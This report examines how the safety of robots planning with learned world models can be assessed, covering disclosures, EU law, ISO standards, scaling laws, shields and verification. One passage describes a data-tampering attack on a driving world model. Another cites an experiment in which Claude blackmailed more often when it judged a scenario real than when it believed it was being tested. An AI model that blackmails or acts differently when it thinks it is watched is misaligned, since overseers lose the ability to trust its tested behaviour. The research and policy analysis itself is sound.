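Few buyers or regulators can run thousands of robot trials, so they depend on what developers disclose and what the law requires developers to prove. The best-known results for released systems concern task performance or the content of generated video. A buyer can't use either to estimate how often a robot arm built on the system would hurt someone.

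### What developers disclose

Meta's paper on V-JEPA 2 gives success rates for reaching, grasping and placing objects with two robot arms. These rates can't serve as a safety record, because a cup left on the table and a cup knocked onto the floor both count as failures. Anyone who builds a product on the model would have to count collisions, spills and excessive force separately.

Nvidia released its Cosmos models in January 2025 with filters that block harmful requests and blur faces in the generated video. The filters deal with offensive content and privacy, so they would miss a video in which a gripper passes through a mug. A robot trained on that video could learn a useless or dangerous movement. Only Google DeepMind's small group of testers can check its claim that Genie 4 simulates collisions accurately.

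The driving company Wayve uses a world model to generate rare traffic situations, such as emergency braking and cars cutting in suddenly, and trains and tests its driving policies on them. *National Security and Policy Implications of World Models* (Tran, 2026), a primer for the American think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, describes this use and an attack on such generators. In February 2026, researchers altered the spatial data that a driving world model relies on, which made vehicles appear or vanish in its videos. Evaluators judged up to 55% of the attacks successful, although the videos still looked normal. Training on the corrupted videos worsened planning performance by roughly 20%. A developer who offers generated scenes as evidence of safety would therefore also have to show that nobody has tampered with the generator.

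Gemini Robotics follows written instructions, so it can be tested with written questions, which V-JEPA 2 can't answer. In 2025, Google DeepMind published a benchmark called ASIMOV alongside it, with questions about whether a situation or an action could injure someone. A correct answer shows that the model can recognise the hazard, but doesn't guarantee that it will move safely. The Gemini Robotics team also searched for unsafe behaviour in generated video, which is closer to a safety test than measuring a success rate.

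The large laboratories also publish safety frameworks, which name capabilities that would trigger stricter precautions. In their 2025 versions, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind set thresholds for dangers such as help with biological weapons and the automation of AI research. None set a threshold for a robot's physical behaviour. The frameworks are designed to prevent catastrophes, so a robot could scald a child without coming near any of the thresholds.

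### Does a model without words count as general-purpose?

The European Union's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain which models these are. By the Commission's summary, still current in May 2026, a model counts if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (basic calculations) and it can generate language, or generate images or video from text.

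V-JEPA 2 outputs latent states, so it fails the second half of this test regardless of how much computation its training used. Cosmos generates video from text and would probably count if its training exceeded the threshold, as would Genie 4. Two companies could therefore train models of the same size on the same videos, and only the company whose model generates video from text would clearly be covered by the rules.

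According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a summary on the law blog Technology's Legal Edge, a model below the threshold can still qualify as general-purpose, and one above it may not. The deciding criterion is "significant generality", which the guidelines don't define. Models with one defined task, such as weather forecasting, probably don't qualify, and a world model that only predicts traffic might not either. A latent world model that could control many kinds of robot for many tasks would more plausibly count as general, even though it produces no words or pictures.

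The classification matters most for models that pose what the AI Act calls systemic risk, which includes loss of control over the model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers of these models must notify the Commission and take steps to ensure the models' safety and security. A company whose latent world model falls outside the definition has no such duties, even if it sells the model to robot makers across Europe, though the robots must still meet the rules for machines.

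### Machines whose behaviour changes

Those rules are in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), or the Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027. It singles out safety components that use machine learning to perform a safety function and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". A safety function reduces a risk, and its failure could increase that risk. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists such components among six categories that an independent body must assess before sale. The same applies to learned safety functions embedded in a machine.

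If a learned hand detector triggers the robot arm's brakes, the detector performs a safety function. An independent body must assess it if its behaviour counts as self-evolving. If a laser scanner with fixed rules stops the arm instead, the learned planner that moves the mugs doesn't need this assessment. Manufacturers therefore have a reason to keep learned models out of safety functions. That is sensible for preventing collisions with people, but a scanner that detects people won't stop the arm from pushing a full mug against a power strip.

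The Machinery Regulation does not define "self-evolving behaviour". Intertek (2025), a testing company, reports considerable debate among engineers and lawyers and suggests that the term may cover more than many engineers assume. On a narrow reading, it covers only machines that continue learning after sale. This would exclude a hand detector built on a frozen encoder, although its behaviour came from training and nobody can read its rules. On a broad reading, the term would cover any safety function that a machine learned.

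For machines that do count, the control system must meet three special requirements:

- It must not make the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space.
- It must allow the recording of data on safety-related decisions, which the manufacturer keeps for a year so that authorities can check compliance.
- It must allow people to correct the machine at all times, to keep it safe.

An engineer could meet the movement-space part of the first requirement by limiting the arm's reach in ordinary software. Limiting the arm to its task is harder, because it could push the mug off the table while staying within its movement space and trying to put the mug on the shelf. The second requirement doesn't guarantee a readable record, since an inspector would need probes or a decoder to interpret a log of latent states.

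Where relevant, such a machine must also tell operators what it is going to do and why, in a way they can understand. A latent planner doesn't produce text, so it can't write an explanation as a language model can, whether or not that explanation would be true. When current technology can't fully meet a requirement, the regulation allows the manufacturer to fall short but requires it to come as close as possible. The practical effect on latent planners will depend largely on how strictly authorities apply this allowance.

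Before selling a machine that will keep learning after sale, the manufacturer must assess any foreseeable hazards from the ways its behaviour is intended to evolve. The regulation's rules for substantial modifications cover only changes that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan, so planned learning may not count as a modification. Safety then depends heavily on the assessment made before sale. This works for a robot that adjusts its grip within fixed limits, but it works badly for open-ended learning, whose results are by definition hard to foresee.

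The regulation excludes several kinds of machine, including motor vehicles covered by their own legislation, machines designed for military or police use, and research machines for temporary use in laboratories. Cars that use driving world models therefore need approval under other rules, and a purpose-built laboratory robot may not need approval under this regulation. The regulation also excludes some household electrical appliances, so manufacturers of home robots may be unsure which law applies.

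### The postponement of the AI rules

Until 2026, the AI Act was also due to apply directly to AI safety devices in machines, so manufacturers faced two overlapping laws, as EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, moved machinery to a list of products to which only a few articles of the AI Act apply directly. It also postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for listed uses, such as biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

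The Commission must now add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. They have to reflect the AI Act's rules on matters such as risk management, training data, human oversight and the reporting of serious incidents. The data rules could matter most for models trained without labels. A manufacturer would have to show that its recordings suit the intended use, and in doing so might find that none of them shows a hand behind a box.

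For about eighteen months, a new robot will have to satisfy the Machinery Regulation without these additions. Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers*, an opinion article, calls this period a limbo. Manufacturers may use standards written for the AI Act in the meantime to show that they comply, but the article objects that standards can't create protections that the law doesn't guarantee. The objection is fair for training data and incident reporting but weaker for the robot's movements, since the limits on task and movement space apply from January 2027.

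The omnibus also narrows the AI Act's notion of a safety component. In its reasons for the change, the European Union explains that whether a system performs a safety function depends on the purpose its provider chose, and it excludes systems meant only for automation or convenience. But a separate clause overrides this exclusion for any system whose failure would endanger health and safety. The arm's planner exists to automate a chore, but if it failed, the arm could pour hot coffee over someone. An inspector could therefore treat the planner as a safety component even if its manufacturer cited the exclusion.

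Member states can now let manufacturers test high-risk AI in machinery under real conditions before sale, following a plan agreed with the authorities. These trials could supply the evidence from ordinary kitchens and warehouses that laboratory tests lack, if someone publishes the failures.

### What robot standards assume

Law sets the aims, and technical standards give engineers numbers to work with. ISO, the international standards organisation, revised its main standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, in 2025. One of its methods for sharing a space with people keeps the robot at a distance that always leaves time to stop. In simplified form, the distance is

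S = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + B + C + Z,

where v_h is the person's speed towards the robot, v_r the robot's speed towards the person, T_r the time the system takes to react and T_s the time the robot takes to stop. B is the distance the robot travels while braking, C allows for a hand that reaches into the monitored area before the sensor responds, and Z allows for errors in measured positions.

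If the person walks at 1.6 metres per second, the arm moves at 0.5 metres per second, and the system reacts in 0.1 seconds and brakes evenly to a stop in another 0.3 seconds, then S is 0.64 + 0.05 + 0.075 metres, or about 77 centimetres, plus C and Z. Because the sum doesn't depend on why the arm is moving, the method works even with an unpredictable planner, provided the arm's top speed and stopping time are known and a sensor reliably detects people.

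This makes the standard useful for learned systems, because engineers can add a predictable stop to a robot whose planner is unpredictable. But a robot that has to hand someone a mug must come closer than 77 centimetres. ISO 10218 offers another method for contact, which limits the robot's force and pressure. Those limits suit a gripper that bumps into an arm, but they need much more thought when the gripper holds a knife or a full cup. Stopping a legged robot can also be dangerous, because it may fall over when it loses power. ISO has begun work on a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for robots that have to balance actively.

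### Rules written for language models

Tran offers policymakers questions instead of recommendations. Several concern gaps in American rules. A risk profile for generative AI from the National Institute of Standards and Technology covers privacy, information security and suppliers, but it was written mainly for language models. A Defense Department manual requires tests of autonomous systems under hostile conditions, but doesn't address whether the simulated world a system trained in is trustworthy. Aviation, medical and nuclear regulators each cover only part of the field.

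Tran also asks whether regulators can rely on testing before release if some flaws appear only once a robot acts on a prediction. Regulators could shift towards monitoring, recalls and legal liability after release. They could also require safeguards that don't depend on observing good behaviour in tests, such as limits built into the design, changes to training, or runtime monitors that can intervene.

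Recalls and liability can work for a robot that chips crockery, because each accident is small and gives the manufacturer a reason to fix the fault. But they come too late for the first person a robot seriously injures. A monitor that can stop the robot would prevent some of those injuries, provided it doesn't rely on the encoder whose blind spot caused the danger.

One disagreement in the primer affects what a regulator could approve. Nabla, a clinical AI company partnered with AMI Labs, argues that systems of this kind leave a clear audit trail because they reason over an explicit internal state. Tran calls JEPA-style models inherently opaque because nothing in their design makes their representations inspectable. Both can be partly right, since a planner can log every state it considered even if no one can interpret the log. A regulator who accepted Nabla's claim would still need evidence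 that the logged states can be interpreted correctly.

Tran's warning that a better world model might help an agent notice that it is being tested is more speculative. The evidence comes from an Anthropic experiment with text-based agents, in which Claude used blackmail in 55.1% of cases when it concluded that the scenario was real and in 6.5% when it believed it was being evaluated. The experiment didn't include an agent with a learned model of the physical world.

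### Prediction is not assurance

In *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (2026), Zou, a researcher at the University of York, argues that predicting what is likely to happen is different from justifying a claim that a system is safe. A safety argument also has to include the assumptions it rests on, the limits within which the system may operate, and what happens when those assumptions fail.

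Her example is poor visibility. A model may learn that collisions are more common in fog, but an engineer needs to know how safety changes when visibility gets worse during a journey. In the notation of causal inference, the difference is between

P(accident | dim) and P(accident | do(dim)).

The left side is the accident rate in recordings that happen to be dim. The right side is the accident rate if something dims the scene and changes nothing else.

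A pattern in recorded data can be the opposite of what happens when conditions change. Suppose operators always slow the robot arm down in dim light, where it spills 1% of mugs, and run it at full speed in bright light, where it spills 2%. A model trained on these recordings would associate dim light with fewer spills. But if a lamp failed while the arm was moving at full speed, the arm might spill 5%. Giving the model the arm's speed wouldn't be enough to predict this, because no recording shows a fast arm in dim light.

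Zou also points out that the perception model, the planner, the simulator, the runtime monitor and the written safety case may each use a different definition of acceptable risk. A monitor might be set to allow a distance of 2 centimetres from a hand while the safety case assumes 10. Each part could pass its own tests, and the safety argument for the whole robot would still be wrong.

The York group proposes an alternative in *Structural Causal World Models for Safety Assurance of AI-based Autonomy* (Zou, Stefanakos and Shahbeigi Roudposhti, 2026). The paper uses "world model" to mean a formal description of the environment, the context and the system's own condition that defines when the system can operate safely, which is quite different from a JEPA. The description combines fixed rules, probabilities and causal links in a form that people can read and a computer can check. For the arm,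 it might record that dim light makes the hand detector less reliable, that a less reliable detector requires a lower speed, and that the arm must stop below a certain light level.

*Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy* (Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti, 2025) recommends causal models of this kind because they allow more rigorous statements about whether safety requirements are complete and consistent. Such a model could run alongside a learned one and restrict when the robot may use it. But somebody has to identify and test the causal links, and the rule about light levels wouldn't take effect if the encoder didn't register the failing lamp.

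## What research would make these systems easier to predict?

Before using a robot arm in a kitchen, a buyer would want to know how often it is likely to hurt someone. Nobody can yet give a reliable figure for an arm that plans with a learned latent state. Researchers would have to solve at least six problems before they could give one, and they could measure progress on all six with existing tools.

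### The danger in a planner's choices

Suppose a planner compares 500 action sequences for moving a mug, and 20 of them would hit a hand. Engineers could run all 500 in an independent simulator and count how many of the 20 are among the world model's ten favourites. If the ranking had nothing to do with danger, the expected number would be

10 × 20 / 500 = 0.4.

A higher average would mean that the search favours dangerous plans. Wang and colleagues recommend reporting this count as part of their comparison of the model's scores with a simulator's. The nearest existing tests, such as Alrasheed and colleagues' comparison with an expert's movements, rank plans by progress towards a goal and ignore danger. Success would mean that the count stays near zero over thousands of starting positions, many with a hand close to the direct route, and that the arm still completes its tasks.

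A second problem is whether the model's risk estimates are accurate for the plans the arm carries out. If the model correctly assigns a 1% risk of contact to each of 1,000 selected plans, usually between 4 and 16 of them should result in contact. Engineers would measure the gap between estimated and observed risk as the planner compares 1, 10, 100 and then 500 plans. The method would succeed if the gap stayed small as the number of plans grew. Wang and colleagues would also vary the planning horizon, the model version and how common the hazards are. The nearest existing work is calibrated model-based reinforcement learning, which connects a model's uncertainty to the agent's performance.

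### Hazards in the latent state

To test whether a model's compressed latent state keeps information about hazards, researchers could film pairs of scenes that differ in one hazard, such as an empty mug and a full one. They could measure how often the planner changes its plan between them, and how often a probe on the latent state tells them apart compared with a detector trained directly on the images. For manipulation, Wang and colleagues suggest testing whether the state records contact, grip, support and fragility, and whether it keeps track of objects that disappear from view.

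The probe would succeed if it matched the image detector on every hazard in a list fixed beforehand, including hazards hidden for several seconds. The closest theoretical result, by Klindt and colleagues, guarantees this only in worlds whose quantities follow a bell curve.

### Forecasting unfamiliar behaviour

A developer could study an agent's training record and write down, before any test, the probability of each possible behaviour in situations that training did not include. The Brier score measures such forecasts. It is the average of

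(p − o)²,

where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the behaviour occurs and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. Brown and Young's forecasts of which object a maze agent would choose are the nearest existing work. Success would mean forecasting a physical robot's choices better than someone who assumes that it will do whatever it did in the most similar training situation.

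### From an internal error to a collision

Engineers can measure prediction errors cheaply, but they don't know which errors lead to harm. They could introduce an error of known size, for example by shifting the hand's position in the latent state by 1, 2 or 5 centimetres, and leave the rest of the system alone. The quantity to measure is

P(collision | do(shift = ε)),

the collision rate when the engineers impose a shift of ε. They could repeat the experiment at each stage of Wang and colleagues' six-stage framework. Success would be a curve, measured in some scenes, that predicts the collision rate in others. An engineer could then set an alarm at the error size where collisions begin to rise.

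The edit may be difficult, as it was for the direction of a ball's motion in V-JEPA 2. The nearest existing work, *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026), links driving models' internal prediction errors to their plans. Wang and colleagues want a common log format that connects each observation to the prediction, the ranking of plans, the action and its physical result.

### Learning on the job

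A robot that keeps learning after sale gradually stops being the robot that engineers tested. Suppose each weekly update has a 1% chance of breaking a safety property without anyone noticing. The chance that this happens at least once in a year is

1 − 0.99⁵² ≈ 0.41.

Researchers should count the hazard tests that the old version passed and the new one fails. Wang and colleagues recommend setting the pass marks before anyone sees the results, and adding newly discovered hazards to the fixed set of tests. They also want developers to track whether repaired faults come back in later versions.

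If an update goes wrong, engineers have to restore the robot's planner, alarm thresholds, controller and stored memory along with the old model, because its safety depends on all of them. Old weights combined with a new alarm threshold could be a system that nobody has tested. Wang and colleagues would count a restoration as successful only if the whole earlier combination is running again before a deadline and passes a quick check.

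Existing methods such as AdaWM, which adapts a driving model to changed conditions, can adjust a world model during use. Wang and colleagues point out that none of these methods shows that the updated system keeps every safety property of the old one. Research on this problem would succeed if a robot could go through a long series of updates, perhaps 50, without failing any hazard test it had previously passed and without ever training on the tests. This matters more if many robots share one model, because a single bad update could cause the same fault in all of them.

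### What the field's own agendas propose

Wang and colleagues end their October 2026 survey with five research directions:

- models that are accurate about the facts that decide between a safe and an unsafe action, over whole plans
- latent states that contain enough information for safety, with monitors that don't share the planner's weaknesses
- long physical tests, and attacks by opponents who adapt to the defence
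- shared standards for evaluation, and better evidence that results from simulation hold in reality
- records of every model's data and versions, with clear authority to withdraw an update

The Shanghai team's *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models*, from July 2026, is mainly a plan for building more capable models. Its three stages are to combine many kinds of sensor data, compress them into one physical representation and scale the result up into interactive simulators. In a shorter section on safety, it proposes stopping rollouts when the model's uncertainty passes a strict threshold. It also recommends combining learned models with control theory or formal verification (mathematical proof that a system obeys a rule). Operators should see a warning when a prediction goes beyond validated conditions, because people tend to trust a realistic simulation even when it is wrong.

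The survey and the roadmap agree that low average prediction error isn't enough, that developers must check a model's predictions against real outcomes, and that a slow response is itself a hazard. Both also treat safety during continued learning as an unsolved problem.

Neither the survey nor the roadmap gives a numerical threshold for when a system is safe enough, though the survey is precise about what to report. None of the survey's five directions or the roadmap's three stages covers forecasting which goal a trained agent will pursue.

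The roadmap's final proposal needs more safeguards than it describes. A world model would find the limit of an agent's abilities and keep generating tasks just beyond it, while a separate evaluator assessed the agent's attempts. The agent would practise in simulation first. But the world model probably has the least data on tasks at the limit of the agent's abilities, and the proposal includes no step for rejecting tasks that are too dangerous to try.

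### Do failures shrink predictably with scale?

The roadmap raises the question of whether larger models and more data will improve physical prediction as steadily as they improved language models. Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, provide a partial answer. They trained world models with between 22 million and 8 billion adjustable numbers on recordings from 12 kinds of robot, always with the same frozen encoder, V-JEPA 2.1. The lowest prediction error at each amount of training computation C followed a scaling law, a formula that predicts performance from the resources used in training:

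L(C) = E + A · C^(α − γ ln C).

L is the average error over a nine-step rollout in unseen scenes, E is the error that more computation cannot remove, and A, α and γ are fitted constants. A fit to models with up to 2 billion parameters predicted the errors of the two larger models on real-robot recordings to within about 0.0006. With the published constants, the error falls from roughly 0.25 at 10²¹ operations to 0.23 at 10²² and 0.22 at 10²³, where it almost reaches E. Zholus and colleagues conclude that their models are close to the limit of what their current data and training method allow.

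The models' abilities appeared more abruptly than their average error changed. In simulation, models began to reach a target position after about 10²⁰ operations and to move around an obstacle after about 10²¹. No model could push an object towards a target until about 10²². The error curve has no step at any of these points, although each new ability gives the robot new ways to cause damage.

The connection between error and behaviour also depended on the training method. At first, a model with 300 million parameters went around the obstacle more successfully than one with a billion. Larger models did better, as expected, when the researchers trained them on ten-step rollouts instead of two-step ones. This may help explain why Alrasheed and colleagues' much larger predictor could plan no further ahead than their small one.

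On a real Franka arm with a single goal photograph, the largest model grasped an object in 67% of attempts, lifted it in 50% and completed a pick-and-place task in 27%. Zholus and colleagues noticed that smaller models often opened the gripper by accident and dropped the object, while models with at least 2 billion parameters kept it closed. Their scaling laws cover prediction error and task performance but not drops or collisions.

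A law for average error can be accurate and still miss a dangerous failure. Suppose a hand is near the gripper in 1 of every 10,000 images, and the model's error on those images is 1.0 instead of 0.2. The average rises by

0.8 / 10,000 = 0.00008,

which is much less than the 0.0006 by which the law missed. The error near hands could therefore stay the same at every scale without affecting the fit.

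Other studies disagree about how well prediction error indicates performance. *Physical AI* cites an experiment in which the version of a policy with the lowest error on held-out recordings did significantly worse at controlling the robot than the version that succeeded most often. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026), a study of a low-cost robot arm, lists the question among its planned follow-ups.

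Two recent studies measure failures directly. In *The Curse of Precision* (2026), the failure rate on three manipulation tasks followed a power law in the number N of training examples,

failure rate = k · N^(−b),

where k and b are constants for each task. If b were 0.5, for instance, cutting failures to a tenth would take 100 times as many examples. But failure here means only that the robot didn't complete the task.

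*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* comes closer to measuring harm, by tracking how often driving policies hit other vehicles or left the road in simulation. Both rates fell along a curved power law as the number of training scenes grew, but for policies that learned by imitation, the improvement levelled off after about 20,000 scenes. Collision rates can therefore follow a scaling law, at least in simulation, but more data of the same kind may stop helping before collisions become rare enough.

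*Teach and Grow* (2026) adds that most such laws describe training before release or extra computation during a single attempt, so they don't cover a robot that keeps learning skills while in use. No published law appears to predict the rate of rare, serious accidents for a system that plans with a world model.

### Shielding

If engineers can't forecast an accident, they can try to make it impossible with a shield, a checker between the planner and the motors that blocks or replaces any action that could break a formal rule.

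Let S be the set of states that obey the rule, and F(s, a) the set of all states that could follow action a in state s. The shield needs the largest set W within S such that

for every s in W, some action a has F(s, a) ⊆ W.

To find W, a program starts with all of S and removes each state from which no action is certain to keep the robot in the set. It repeats this with the smaller set until no more states need to be removed, and the states that remain are W. While the robot works, the shield allows an action only if every state it could lead to is in W.

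Suppose the rule is that the mug must stay on the table, and there is a wet patch along the edge where a mug keeps sliding whatever the arm does. No action is certain to save a mug on the patch, so the program removes the patch from W. The shield then blocks any push that could carry the mug onto the patch. A checker that looked only one step ahead would allow such a push, since the mug would still be on the table afterwards.

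For smooth movements, engineers can use a safety filter that changes the planner's command as little as possible. Let d be the distance in metres between the gripper and a hand, and let h = d − 0.1, so that h is negative when the gripper is closer than 10 centimetres. If u₀ is the planner's command, the filter chooses the command u that solves

minimise ‖u − u₀‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −αh.

The function h is called a control barrier function. If α = 2 per second and the hand stays still, the gripper may approach at up to 1 metre per second when it is 60 centimetres away and up to 0.2 metres per second when it is 20 centimetres away. It must stop at 10 centimetres. The planner can be any network, because the limit applies to whatever command it sends.

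Wang and colleagues describe several tests on physical machines. SafeDPA added a safety filter to learned components and kept adapting when a small radio-controlled car met disturbances that it hadn't trained on. Recovery RL learns in advance which regions are risky and hands control to a separate recovery policy. Researchers tested it on a physical obstacle-avoidance task. These are experimental results, not mathematical guarantees, which hold only under their assumptions about the machine and the size of the disturbances.

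A shield protects only against outcomes that its rule forbids and its model includes. A rule about the mug doesn't protect a power strip, and a shield whose model omits the wet patch will allow the push. But if the model allows for too many possible outcomes, W can be empty and the arm unable to move.

The shield must also be able to detect the hazard, so it shouldn't rely on the planner's latent state. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) warn in *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* of a "predictive safety illusion" when a world model serves as the checker, because a confident but wrong prediction makes a dangerous action look safe.

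### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) describes a family of safety approaches for AI systems in general, each with three components. A world model describes how the AI system affects its surroundings, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof that the system meets the specification, or a reliable upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

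The world model needs to describe only the effects that matter to the specification. Where possible, it should also allow for more outcomes than will really occur. Suppose the specification requires the chance of the mug falling in the next minute to stay below one in a million. The model could predict that a push moves the mug between 5 and 15 centimetres, rather than exactly 10. The verifier would check every combination of pushes and distances, so the proof would still apply if the mug slid 12 centimetres.

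The main objection is that such a proof is only as good as the world model. Let ε be the limit that the verifier has proved on the probability of harm when the model holds, and δ the chance that something happens which the model doesn't include. Then

P(harm) ≤ ε + δ.

With ε = 0.000001 and δ = 0.01, the limit is about 1%, and a proof ten times stronger would hardly change it. The proof can't supply δ, because δ concerns what the model leaves out. Engineers would have to estimate δ by testing in real kitchens, which, as with any other rare failure, would take thousands of trials without a failure.

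Proponents accept that a guarantee depends on the model and the specification, and they have proposed ways to make both more reliable. The 2024 framework allows several world models, so a guarantee needn't depend on just one. In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan for a British research programme on such guarantees, Nora Ammann proposes tools that show people hidden assumptions and counterexamples. She also proposes monitoring during use, to check whether new observations fit the model. If the mug slid 20 centimetres when the model allowed at most 15, the arm would stop.

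This reply is convincing when the first mismatch is harmless and stopping is safe, but not when the first mismatch is the mug landing on someone's foot. Still, people can read and dispute a written assumption about how far a mug slides, which they can't do with one encoded in a network's weights.

Progress since 2024 has mostly been in software. The Safeguarded AI programme at ARIA, a British public agency that funds ambitious research, originally aimed to show AI controlling physical systems under mathematical guarantees. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains why David Dalrymple, first author of the 2024 framework and the programme's director at the time, cancelled the part that would have developed specialised AI. General models were improving so quickly that he expected them to acquire the necessary skills anyway. His leading idea for a first demonstration was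 a firewall with a proof of correctness.

Ammann, who succeeded him, reports that the programme has moved £18 million into tools for modelling and proof, and that its first applications will be in cybersecurity. She also thinks countries are less likely to agree in time to deploy powerful AI only behind verified "gatekeepers", which was one of the original aims. Robots in human environments remain on a long list of possible applications, but the programme ends in 2027.

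Software is a more promising place to start because its rules are written down. Ammann cites seL4, an operating system kernel with a proof of correctness, which withstood sustained attacks in tests that included a manned helicopter. That success depended on an accurate formal description of the software, and nobody has a comparable description of a physical setting such as a kitchen.

Some researchers want robots to learn a description of their environment that a verifier can use. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that an agent build a symbolic version of its world model as it learns, and measure how much the two differ. VELM, one of the methods in Wang and colleagues' survey, already learns a readable model of its environment and builds a shield from it. If the two models' predictions differed by at most 2 centimetres, a verifier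 could add that margin to every predicted slide. But the agent can measure the difference only where it has data, so a wet patch it has never encountered could still make the mug slide further than the proof allows.
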